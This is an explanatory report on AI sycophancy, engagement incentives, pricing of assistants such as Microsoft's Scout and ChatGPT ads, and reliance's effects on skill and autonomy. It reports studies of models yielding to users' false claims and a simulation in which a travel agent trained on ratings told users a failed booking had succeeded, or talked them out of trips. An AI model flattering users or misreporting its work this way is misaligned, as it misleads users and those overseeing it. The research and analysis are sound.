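People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

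The other two experiments had 1,605 participants, who imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person asking. The effects on judgment were larger. Approval made people 62 per cent more convinced that they were right in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system instead of a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on them.

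These results only partly support the assumption behind the sales forecast example. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The paper's claim that sycophancy "drives engagement" goes further than its evidence, because the 13 per cent figure comes from a question people answered straight after one conversation, and the researchers did not check whether anyone came back.

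In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave each participant one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one was told to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 per cent and the most agreeable version 8.7 per cent.

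Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the extra-agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

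Only about 50 people tested each version in each task, so the study could easily have missed small differences. Still, it suggests that a company would gain little approval by making an ordinary model more flattering, and might lose some by making it more accurate. If so, a company that trains on approval has more reason to keep a model's existing flattery than to add more.

### How sycophantic models were in 2026

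Cheng and colleagues did the first part of their research on models that are now old. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested between March and August 2025. More recent tests show that the problem remains, though its size depends heavily on the test.

In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a user who was sure of something false and argued for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A tested model "collapsed" if it stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed after five turns and after 25.

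| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which the model was wrong before any argument. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own score. Few users would argue 25 times about how traffic lights detect cars, so the five-turn figures, which are still high, are probably a better guide to everyday use.

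Tang and colleagues examined cases in which a model gave in to the user and its written reasoning could be read. In 50 to 89 per cent of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as lying, but its answer still agreed.

Companies do try to reduce sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing), so pushing too hard against flattery can make an assistant needlessly gloomy. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on 42 per cent of the false facts within five turns, so a model can improve a great deal on its maker's tests and still give way easily under repeated pressure.

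Most studies also test models through the developer interface, not the apps the public uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two using 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The apps were generally more sycophantic, for instance in softening criticism the user deserved. Where the difference was largest, the odds of a sycophantic answer were more than seven times as high in the app.

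DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each side in turn, its app told both people they were not at fault in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 82.3 per cent through the developer connection. Klem and Peters tested slightly older models than SPINE did, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones than either study used. Scout adds its own instructions and memory to its model, so only testing Scout itself would reliably show how sycophantic it is.

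### When the assistant acts as well as talks

No public evidence shows that anyone trained Scout's models on retention. Microsoft says it evaluates Scout partly by how users rate individual answers, but a company can measure ratings without training on them. Scout's users can also choose models from Anthropic, whose training Shahine's team probably doesn't control.

If a developer trained a work agent on user approval, its users might have more serious problems than flattery. An agent also decides what to mention and when to interrupt, and users can't easily rate decisions they don't know about.

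Suppose an agent checks invoices and finds one with a 5 per cent chance of containing a $2,000 error. Asking the user to look at it would take $10 of working time and save $100 on average (0.05 × $2,000), so the agent should ask. But in 19 out of 20 such cases the invoice will be fine. A busy user may give a thumbs-down to each needless interruption, and training on those ratings would teach the agent to keep quiet. When it lets a bad invoice through, the user may not notice for months, too late to rate the decision.

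Training on engagement would instead push the agent to interrupt its user more. If the company counts each opened alert as use, the agent is rewarded for asking about an invoice with only a 0.1 per cent chance of the same error, even though the check costs $10 and saves $2 on average. An agent may therefore interrupt too little or too much, depending on what its developer rewards.

In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, an agent booked travel with a tool that failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted it. After training, the agent often told them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the agent learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. A work agent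 that behaved like this might report that it had filed an expense claim when it hadn't, or suggest that the claim wasn't worth the trouble.

Agents have one advantage over chatbots that give personal advice, because many of their actions leave records a developer can check. The developer can reward the agent only if the airline has a reservation in the user's name, instead of asking whether the user was pleased. That would catch a false report of success, but it might miss the remark about the weather, since a traveler who decides to stay home has no reservation to look for.

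## Which business models reward heavier use

Companies that train or design an assistant to bring people back usually hope to profit from it, but more use doesn't always bring in more money. Every answer takes computing power, whereas showing someone another Instagram post costs almost nothing. Agents are especially expensive to run. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) warns customers that long-running agent work "requires significant compute resources". Depending on how a company charges, it can therefore make the most money from its heavy users or lose money on them.

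AI companies mostly charge in four ways. With a flat subscription, a person pays the same amount every month. With a per-employee license, often called a seat, an employer pays a fixed price for each worker who has access. With usage billing, the customer pays for the work the assistant does. With advertising, the assistant is free or cheap, and other companies pay to appear beside its answers.

### A light user and a heavy user

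Suppose each request costs the provider 2 cents in computing. A light user who makes 100 requests a month then costs $2, and a heavy user who makes 2,000 costs $40. The table uses invented prices to show the revenue from each user minus these costs.

| Model | Light user: revenue − cost = margin | Heavy user: revenue − cost = margin |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, $20 a month | $20 − $2 = $18 | $20 − $40 = −$20 |
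| Employee license, $30 a month | $30 − $2 = $28 | $30 − $40 = −$10 |
| Usage billing, 3 cents a request | $3 − $2 = $1 | $60 − $40 = $20 |
| Advertising, 2.5 cents a request | $2.50 − $2 = $0.50 | $50 − $40 = $10 |

With a subscription or a license, the provider loses 2 cents on every extra request, so the most profitable customer this month is one who pays but rarely uses the product. With usage billing, the provider earns 1 cent on each extra request.

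Advertising makes a profit of half a cent per request in this example, but that could easily change. If the ads brought in 1.5 cents per request, the company would lose $10 a month on the heavy user. A company with an ad-funded assistant gains from heavy use only while ad revenue exceeds computing costs. Social media companies rarely have trouble covering their computing costs with ads.

### Why a license seller still wants daily use

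An unused license is very profitable until the customer stops paying for it. Suppose an employer renews only the seats that people used regularly in the first year. An employee who never opens the assistant brings in $360 that year and nothing in the second. One who makes 400 requests a month costs the seller $8 a month, leaving a monthly margin of $22, or $528 over two years. The heavy user in the table would lose the seller $240 over the same two years.

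A company that sells licenses therefore has good reason to want its customers to form a habit, as long as the habit costs little to serve. An employee who asks for a summary of the morning's email every day is close to ideal. The daily dependence in phase one of the Scout plan suits this interest well, though longer sessions with the agent might only add to the computing bill.

### Microsoft's seats and meters

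Microsoft charges $30 a month for an enterprise seat of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant it sells to companies that use its office software. In January, Microsoft had 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3 per cent, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million seats on its July earnings call. At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3 per cent of its $331 billion annual revenue. Actual Copilot revenue is probably lower, since large customers tend to negotiate discounts.

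Microsoft did not update the seat count in October. When an analyst asked about it, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, replied that the company had talked about "momentum in revenue and usage" instead, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Nadella had said daily users were up nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. In July he told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". He also said new customers now took days rather than months to reach "high usage", meaning more than 80 per cent of their users were active each month.

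Nadella also reported record user satisfaction, so Microsoft measures more than use. But daily use clearly matters to how it presents Copilot to investors, as one would expect from a company that needs customers to renew millions of seats.

In June, Microsoft also began charging by use for Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks on request. In Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing*, Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot and agents, compared the new plan to filling a gas tank. He said customers' computing needs varied too much for a single license, and called usage billing "the only way to make the model work". The heavy user in the table is an example of this variation. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, switched its coding assistant to usage billing on 1 June and described the change as a step toward a "sustainable" business.

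Microsoft announced Scout the next day and charged for its use through GitHub from the start. The preview had no separate price. According to Microsoft's *Admin access overview*, Scout requires a GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise license and uses the person's GitHub account for "token billing". Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's products and licensing, the licenses cost $19 and $39 a month and include credits worth a cent each.

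Scout users also needed other Microsoft subscriptions. In a reply to *Microsoft Introduces Scout* (JohnNaguib, 2026), a customer, Stephen Cupp, complained that paying $52.50 a month wasn't enough and that the necessary subscriptions would cost $62. Requiring paid subscriptions is a strange way to get people hooked, since companies usually do that by offering free access first.

But Microsoft has given some use away. GitHub added promotional credits worth $30 or $70 per user per month from June to August. Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* (2026) reported that early users of Cowork paid nothing until July. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Capacity Packs promotion* describes an offer of 125,000 free credits a month for services such as Cowork and Autopilot, worth $1,250 at a cent each. Such offers can be a first step toward lock-in, but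 free trials are also a normal way to sell software that people haven't tried.

Autopilot, as Scout is now called, charges credits on top of the $30 seat. Directions on Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a company with 6,000 seats, which cost $2.16 million a year. If one employee in ten used $100 of agent work a week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, more than the seats. The $100 is an assumption by Directions on Microsoft. Autopilot was still in early access in November, so it can't have earned much yet.

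Under usage billing, the customer pays when an agent does unnecessary work. Suppose a forgotten agent checks its owner's inbox 18 times a day and uses 5 cents of credits each time. Over 21 working days, it would use $18.90 of credits without helping anyone. Under a fixed license, Microsoft would bear the computing cost and have a reason to stop the checks, but with usage billing it may profit from them.

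Microsoft also gains when people accept certain suggestions. Spataro explains that Copilot's Auto feature, which chooses a model for each task, may recommend moving complex work from Chat to Cowork. The seat covers everyday chat, but Cowork uses credits. The user has to agree to the move, and Cowork may well be better for the job, but the user can't easily tell whether a cheaper option would have been enough. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) also announced "proactive task recommendations" for Cowork.

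Unlike Instagram users, customers see a bill, which gives them a reason to control use. They can set spending limits for employees, teams or departments, and Lamanna said in June that the service was off by default. But AlphaBOLD's *Guide to Microsoft Copilot Pricing & Licensing* reports that from 1 December, new Copilot Business licenses bought through Microsoft's partners have usage billing switched on for services including Cowork. The default limit is 4,000 credits ($40) per user per month, which is more than an enterprise seat costs. Administrators can change the limit, but many people never change default settings.

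### When a company wants less use

Nadella told engineers that addiction was a "non goal". Nine days later, on 13 June, Okemwa (2026) quoted him in *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"* as saying, "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive." Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible. Nadella also called it costly and told Microsoft's staff to stop wasting tokens and use AI more intelligently.

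Nadella was using "addictive" loosely, and Shahine's team may have been too. He also had a commercial reason to complain, since Microsoft pays when its own employees use powerful models for simple jobs. A company can object to this kind of use while selling the same models to others.

In October Nadella told investors that Microsoft didn't want customers to "overbuy one thing and then feel like they're token maxing". Customers who think they have wasted money will probably spend less next year. He also said that 90 per cent of Copilot queries now go through Auto, which Spataro says spends less when a task doesn't need more power. This saves Microsoft money on work that the seat covers. On metered work, it should lower the customer's bill, which may reduce Microsoft's revenue from that task but makes the customer more willing to hand over another.

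Microsoft can want people to rely on Copilot for more of their work while using fewer tokens for each task. Nadella's remark shows that the company doesn't want every kind of use to grow, but it is consistent with the phase-one aim of daily dependence.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI also has several sources of revenue, but unlike Microsoft, it has a huge number of users who pay nothing. In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. That means about 4 per cent of users were on those plans. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users.

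OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. It limited them to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, and showed none on more expensive plans (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI announced that by 31 August ads were available in more than 40 countries and had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 24 September, it listed 63 countries for advertisers (Rijo, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026).

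In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and Friar's figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak, so actual revenue over the next year could be lower.

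Spread over a billion users, $3 billion is $3 per person per year. At the invented cost of 2 cents a request, that would cover about three requests a week. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's real cost for a free answer may be much lower and many users see no ads, but it suggests that advertising may not yet make a free user who sends many messages profitable. OpenAI also lets free users decline ads if they accept fewer messages a day, which makes sense if ads help cover the cost of each message.

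OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that ads do not influence those answers, and that advertisers can't see private conversations. It chooses ads using the topic of the current conversation and, depending on the user's settings and country, other information such as past chats. During the test, it kept ads away from subjects such as mental health and politics. OpenAI does not describe in either announcement how it checks that the answers stay independent.

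By August, most ad campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. A short conversation about running shoes may therefore earn OpenAI more from ads than a two-hour conversation about loneliness, which may earn nothing. This gives OpenAI less reason than Instagram to keep people on its product for longer, and more reason to become the place they go whenever they want to buy something.

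PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks* reports that OpenAI has also promised that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". PPC Land doubts that OpenAI will keep this promise when it has quarterly revenue targets to meet, because every platform that depends on advertising is under pressure to make people spend more time on it. Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it can still try to make people come back more often.

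In November 2025, The New York Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" the previous month, telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can reach such a target by making a better product, without getting anyone to stay longer per visit. But OpenAI set this target before ChatGPT carried any ads, so competition for users was enough to produce it. This counts against Battelle's view that the worry about addictive products is really about advertising.

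### Whether attachment could become an advertising metric

MediaPost argues that advertisers may soon care more about users' attachment to an agent than about clicks or screen time. Someone who lets an agent find and buy products will see fewer ads, but a company that wants to keep them as a customer may value their loyalty to the agent.

There is no sign that Scout is funded by advertising. Microsoft's access guide and the administrators' notice that Itelio copied describe billing through GitHub and don't mention ads. MediaPost calls Scout "a tool that supports advertised products" but names no ad or advertiser. Microsoft does sell ads elsewhere. In October, Nadella told investors that time spent viewing LinkedIn's feed had risen 15 per cent in a year, so the company's statement that "our goal isn't more screen time" evidently applies only to Scout.

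The argument is more plausible as a prediction about shopping agents. Suppose an agent places 50 orders a month for an office and a person checks only two of them. A printer ink supplier would pay a lot to be the agent's default choice. It would want to know how often people overrule the agent, and would learn very little from minutes of use.

An agent that takes money to favor one supplier serves its users less well, and an employer already paying for seats and credits would have good reason to object. The risk is probably greater with free consumer agents, particularly if their users would find it hard to leave. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, but that could mean many things and doesn't amount to a plan to sell an agent's choices.

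### Kotaku's two ways to recover the money

Walker claims in Kotaku that AI companies have only two ways to recoup their investment. They can hook people and then charge them "massive prices", or they can sell the private data they have collected to advertisers. As evidence of the first, Walker points to sudden cost increases for programmers who use Claude and Copilot.

GitHub's change in June partly fits this description. It kept its basic prices but began counting tokens instead of requests, which meant long sessions with powerful models could cost much more. Some programmers had built their work around the old terms and now faced larger bills. But if the old price didn't cover the cost of serving heavy users, GitHub would have needed to raise it whether or not anyone was hooked. Prices far above the cost of computing would be better evidence for Walker, but Microsoft doesn't publish its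 costs per user.

Walker also leaves out less sinister ways to make money. A company can charge a modest margin for work that customers value and could buy elsewhere, or it can rent out computing power. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took in more than $100 billion in the last fiscal year, though much of that had nothing to do with AI. Falling costs help too. Microsoft said in July that its systems could process four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, so a given price can cover more use.

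A company can sell ads without selling people's data. OpenAI says it matches ads to conversations itself and gives advertisers only aggregate results. That may not reassure someone who dislikes having private conversations used for advertising.

Microsoft can also afford to wait before trying to get more money from Scout's users. It had $18.6 billion in free cash flow in the quarter to September, even after heavy spending on data centers. Companies with less money may have to raise prices sooner, and some may never recover their investment. Customers who depend on their products might then have to find a replacement at short notice.

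## What reliance on assistants does to skill, judgment and autonomy

A company that suddenly has to replace its assistant will find out how much of the work its staff can still do themselves. Most staff may lose only some convenience. But a few may discover that they have been passing on the assistant's mistakes for months, that they have forgotten how to do a task, or that the assistant has been making decisions they would rather have made themselves.

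Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output, or delegating to it, more than its reliability or the user's own aims warrant. Researchers often define it more narrowly. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines it as only accepting incorrect recommendations. That definition leaves out a trainee who took a job to learn it but spends the year getting correct answers from an assistant.

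Reliance on an assistant can cause one kind of harm without the others. A bookkeeper whose agent makes no mistakes will never approve a wrong figure because of it, but may forget how to reconcile the accounts. An experienced manager may lose no skill and still regret letting an agent write to a colleague whose father has died.

### Accepting wrong output

Someone who checked everything an assistant did would save very little time. Checking is worthwhile when:

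chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose an agent files a worker's expense claims. An error that gets through costs $50 to fix, and a check takes $2 of working time and always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile if the agent gets more than 4 per cent of claims wrong ($2 ÷ $50). If the real rate is 6 per cent but she believes it is 1 per cent, she will skip the checks and lose an average of $1 per claim compared with checking. If the real rate is 1 per cent but she believes it is 6 per cent, she will check everything and waste an average of $1.50 per claim. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which workers who overrate an AI delegate too much and those who underrate it miss out on gains.

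People seem to have trouble telling good AI answers from bad ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, which seems too strong, because on average people did no worse with the AI's wrong answers than they did alone.

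The survey by Lee and colleagues is closer to ordinary office work. Six of its seven authors worked at Microsoft, and Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe what they had done with it. The participants gave 936 examples and reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of them, for instance by checking a source or rewriting a draft.

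The odds that a person reported thinking critically fell by about half for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, and rose by about 30 per cent for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task.

This could be overreliance or good sense. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix the commas in an email has good reason to be confident and little reason to check. The researchers did not test whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't tell the two apart. They also surveyed people only once, so they can't show that AI made anybody worse at thinking, and they say they have not established causation.

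People may also describe their own habits inaccurately. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system.

Of the 319 people, 83 gave trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason, 58 had trouble judging its answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results, because missing the quota could mean losing the job. A warning to check the AI's work would not help this person, who already knows it needs checking.

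Lee and colleagues also worry about easy tasks. They cite an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine cases, a person still has to handle the difficult ones, but with fewer routine cases to practice on. A worker may be sensible to skip checking each simple claim and still end up badly prepared to check a complicated one.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

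The strongest evidence on learning comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, which Bastani and colleagues describe in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practiced mathematics with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a control group had no AI.

The ordinary assistant raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent, and the version with hints by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 per cent lower than a control group that had never had one, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as the control group. Some students had therefore learned less despite scoring higher in practice. But these were teenagers learning new material, so the result is weak evidence about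 an accountant who learned the job 20 years ago.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on adults. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (17 per cent in the paper), or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The group was also not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise an AI that writes it.

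Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning.

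The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect fully agentic tools to do more damage because users have less to do, but they tested only a chat assistant. Anthropic supported the research and published its own summary of the results, although it sells a coding agent and the results are unlikely to help sales.

The researchers had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of participants told not to use it did so anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after a stricter warning. They were online workers paid a fixed fee, which gave them an incentive to finish quickly, so this is better evidence that AI is convenient than that they depended on it.

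Two other studies suggest that the damage comes from letting AI replace practice. In the logic puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI improved more slowly, except those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. In both studies, weaker learners may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

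The best evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. The study looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

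One study looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before AI arrived at their clinics, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these examinations. In the three months after, when they were using AI for other patients, they found them in 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the kind of patient could explain part of the fall.

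A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three of them got better and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but afterwards they were not clearly better or worse than at the start.

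The results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors may have been paying less attention, which is easier to correct than a lost skill. The studies also counted different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase.

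A worker with an always-on agent is more like the Polish doctors, since the agent handles most cases and the worker does an occasional one by hand. The Norwegian results give some reason to hope that the worker's skill would soon return if the employer cancelled the agent, but the Norwegian doctors had still done every examination themselves, with the AI only pointing things out. An accountant whose agent closes the books overnight gets much less practice.

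Nobody has yet measured these effects across whole workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly shown better performance with AI and flat or lower skill without it, but does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. That is a fair reading. The evidence that AI can hinder learning something new is fairly strong, but the evidence that it makes experienced people forget what they know is still limited.

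### Ceding choices

People can also hand over decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025. They had Claude models rate each conversation for the risk that it would give the user a false picture of reality, or that the user was leaving moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI.

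Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of a false picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers found signs in about one in 5,600 conversations that the user had already acted against their own values. Typically, the user had asked Claude what to say to a partner, an ex or a relative, sent the message it wrote, and regretted it. Some told Claude that the message "wasn't me".

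People tended to rate the risky conversations above average, but rated them well below average when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. A company that asks for a rating as soon as a message is written will therefore often record users' approval but not their later regret, so training on these ratings has risks beyond sycophancy.

These figures are rough. Most people who regret a message probably never tell the chatbot, so the true number is likely to be higher. On the other hand, a conversation that carries a risk may do no harm, since someone who asks for a script may know exactly what they want to say. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels. They also studied a consumer chatbot, and a work agent probably gets fewer questions about personal decisions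 such as whom to marry.

Most people seem to want to make important decisions themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much they would let an agent do in nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health and professional work. Many were happy for an agent to do most of a task if they kept the final say. Those who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation.

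People were very willing to delegate communication, yet messages are what Claude's users most visibly regretted. They may have been thinking of messages like a reply to a landlord, which is easier to delegate than a reply to an ex-husband, but an agent with access to the inbox can write both.

### What autonomy requires

Whether someone has given up a decision or only a chore depends on what autonomy is. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, in which he observed that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt's concern is whether people act on the desires they want to act on.

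Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict, who hates the craving but gives in to it as if to an outside force, with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad of it. Neither could stop, but Frankfurt held that the willing addict still takes the drug freely. On this view, being unable to do without something is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

Many philosophers find Frankfurt's account of autonomy too generous, because it looks at how a person's desires fit together now and pays little attention to where they came from. If a company has spent years shaping what its users like, their approval of the result is weak evidence of their autonomy.

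In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum address part of this gap by defining manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which typically works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes the acceptable alternatives, so people know when either is happening to them. Manipulated people may think they made the decision entirely by themselves.

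This suggests testing an influence by explaining it to the person and seeing whether it still works. A reminder to submit a report passes easily. An alert that a company sends mainly to raise its usage figures would probably annoy anyone who knew the reason.

The definition does not easily cover influence that people notice. A companion app that makes its user feel guilty for saying goodbye hides very little, and most people would still call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues could reply that the company's purpose remains hidden even when the guilt is obvious, but that stretches the word "hidden".

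### Three invented users of Scout

Ruth lets Scout handle her calendar and is delighted. She never liked scheduling, and she uses the time she saves to train two new colleagues. On Frankfurt's account she has lost no autonomy, because this is how she wants to work, even if she would now find it hard to manage without Scout.

But Ruth endorses the arrangement as she understands it. Suppose Scout treats her weekly lunch with the trainees as low priority and keeps moving it to make room for status meetings. Her calendar would no longer reflect what she cares about, and she might take months to notice. If this is just a crude rule, nobody has manipulated her. If someone had designed the rule to create more work for Scout and hidden that from her, Susser and colleagues could reasonably call it manipulation. Either way, she could detect the problem by looking at what Scout moved in the past month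 and asking whether she would have done the same.

Daniel can't stop checking what Scout has done. He opens it at dinner, wishes he hadn't and opens it again. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, although this behavior alone wouldn't amount to a clinical addiction. He trusts the agent too little to leave it alone, which is the opposite of overreliance. His autonomy still suffers, but a measure of overreliance wouldn't detect that.

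Whether anyone has manipulated Daniel depends on why he checks. If Scout once sent a client the wrong file, he may have good reason to be nervous, and better software would help him more than self-control. If the alerts arrive at unpredictable times because a designer found that this made people open the app, the designer is manipulating him without his knowledge. Nothing published about Scout shows that it works this way.

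Marta's employer requires her to use Scout to process insurance claims. Nobody has hidden anything from her. She would prefer to do the work herself, but she complies because she wants to keep her job. Frankfurt's account doesn't fit her case well, because she may fully endorse the desire she acts on even though her options are poor.

Few people think an employer threatens its staff's autonomy by making them use a spreadsheet. Marta's case is worse if her manager also sets a target of 80 claims a day and holds her responsible for every mistake. She then has to answer for decisions she has no time to examine, much like the sales representative in the survey by Lee and colleagues. She may also lose a skill that her next employer would have paid for, and she bears most of that loss while her present employer gets the savings.

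### Calculators, maps and secretaries

The case against these worries is strong. People have always relied on tools and on each other, and autonomy has never meant doing everything alone. A chief executive with a good secretary doesn't know the train times or where to find last year's contract, yet has more control over the day than a colleague who handles all of this alone. For someone with a poor memory or severe dyslexia, an assistant may make an independent working life possible.

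Earlier technologies also raised such fears. Lee and colleagues recall that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. In 2003, Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies of calculator use in schools and found that calculators had not held back pupils' mathematical skills.

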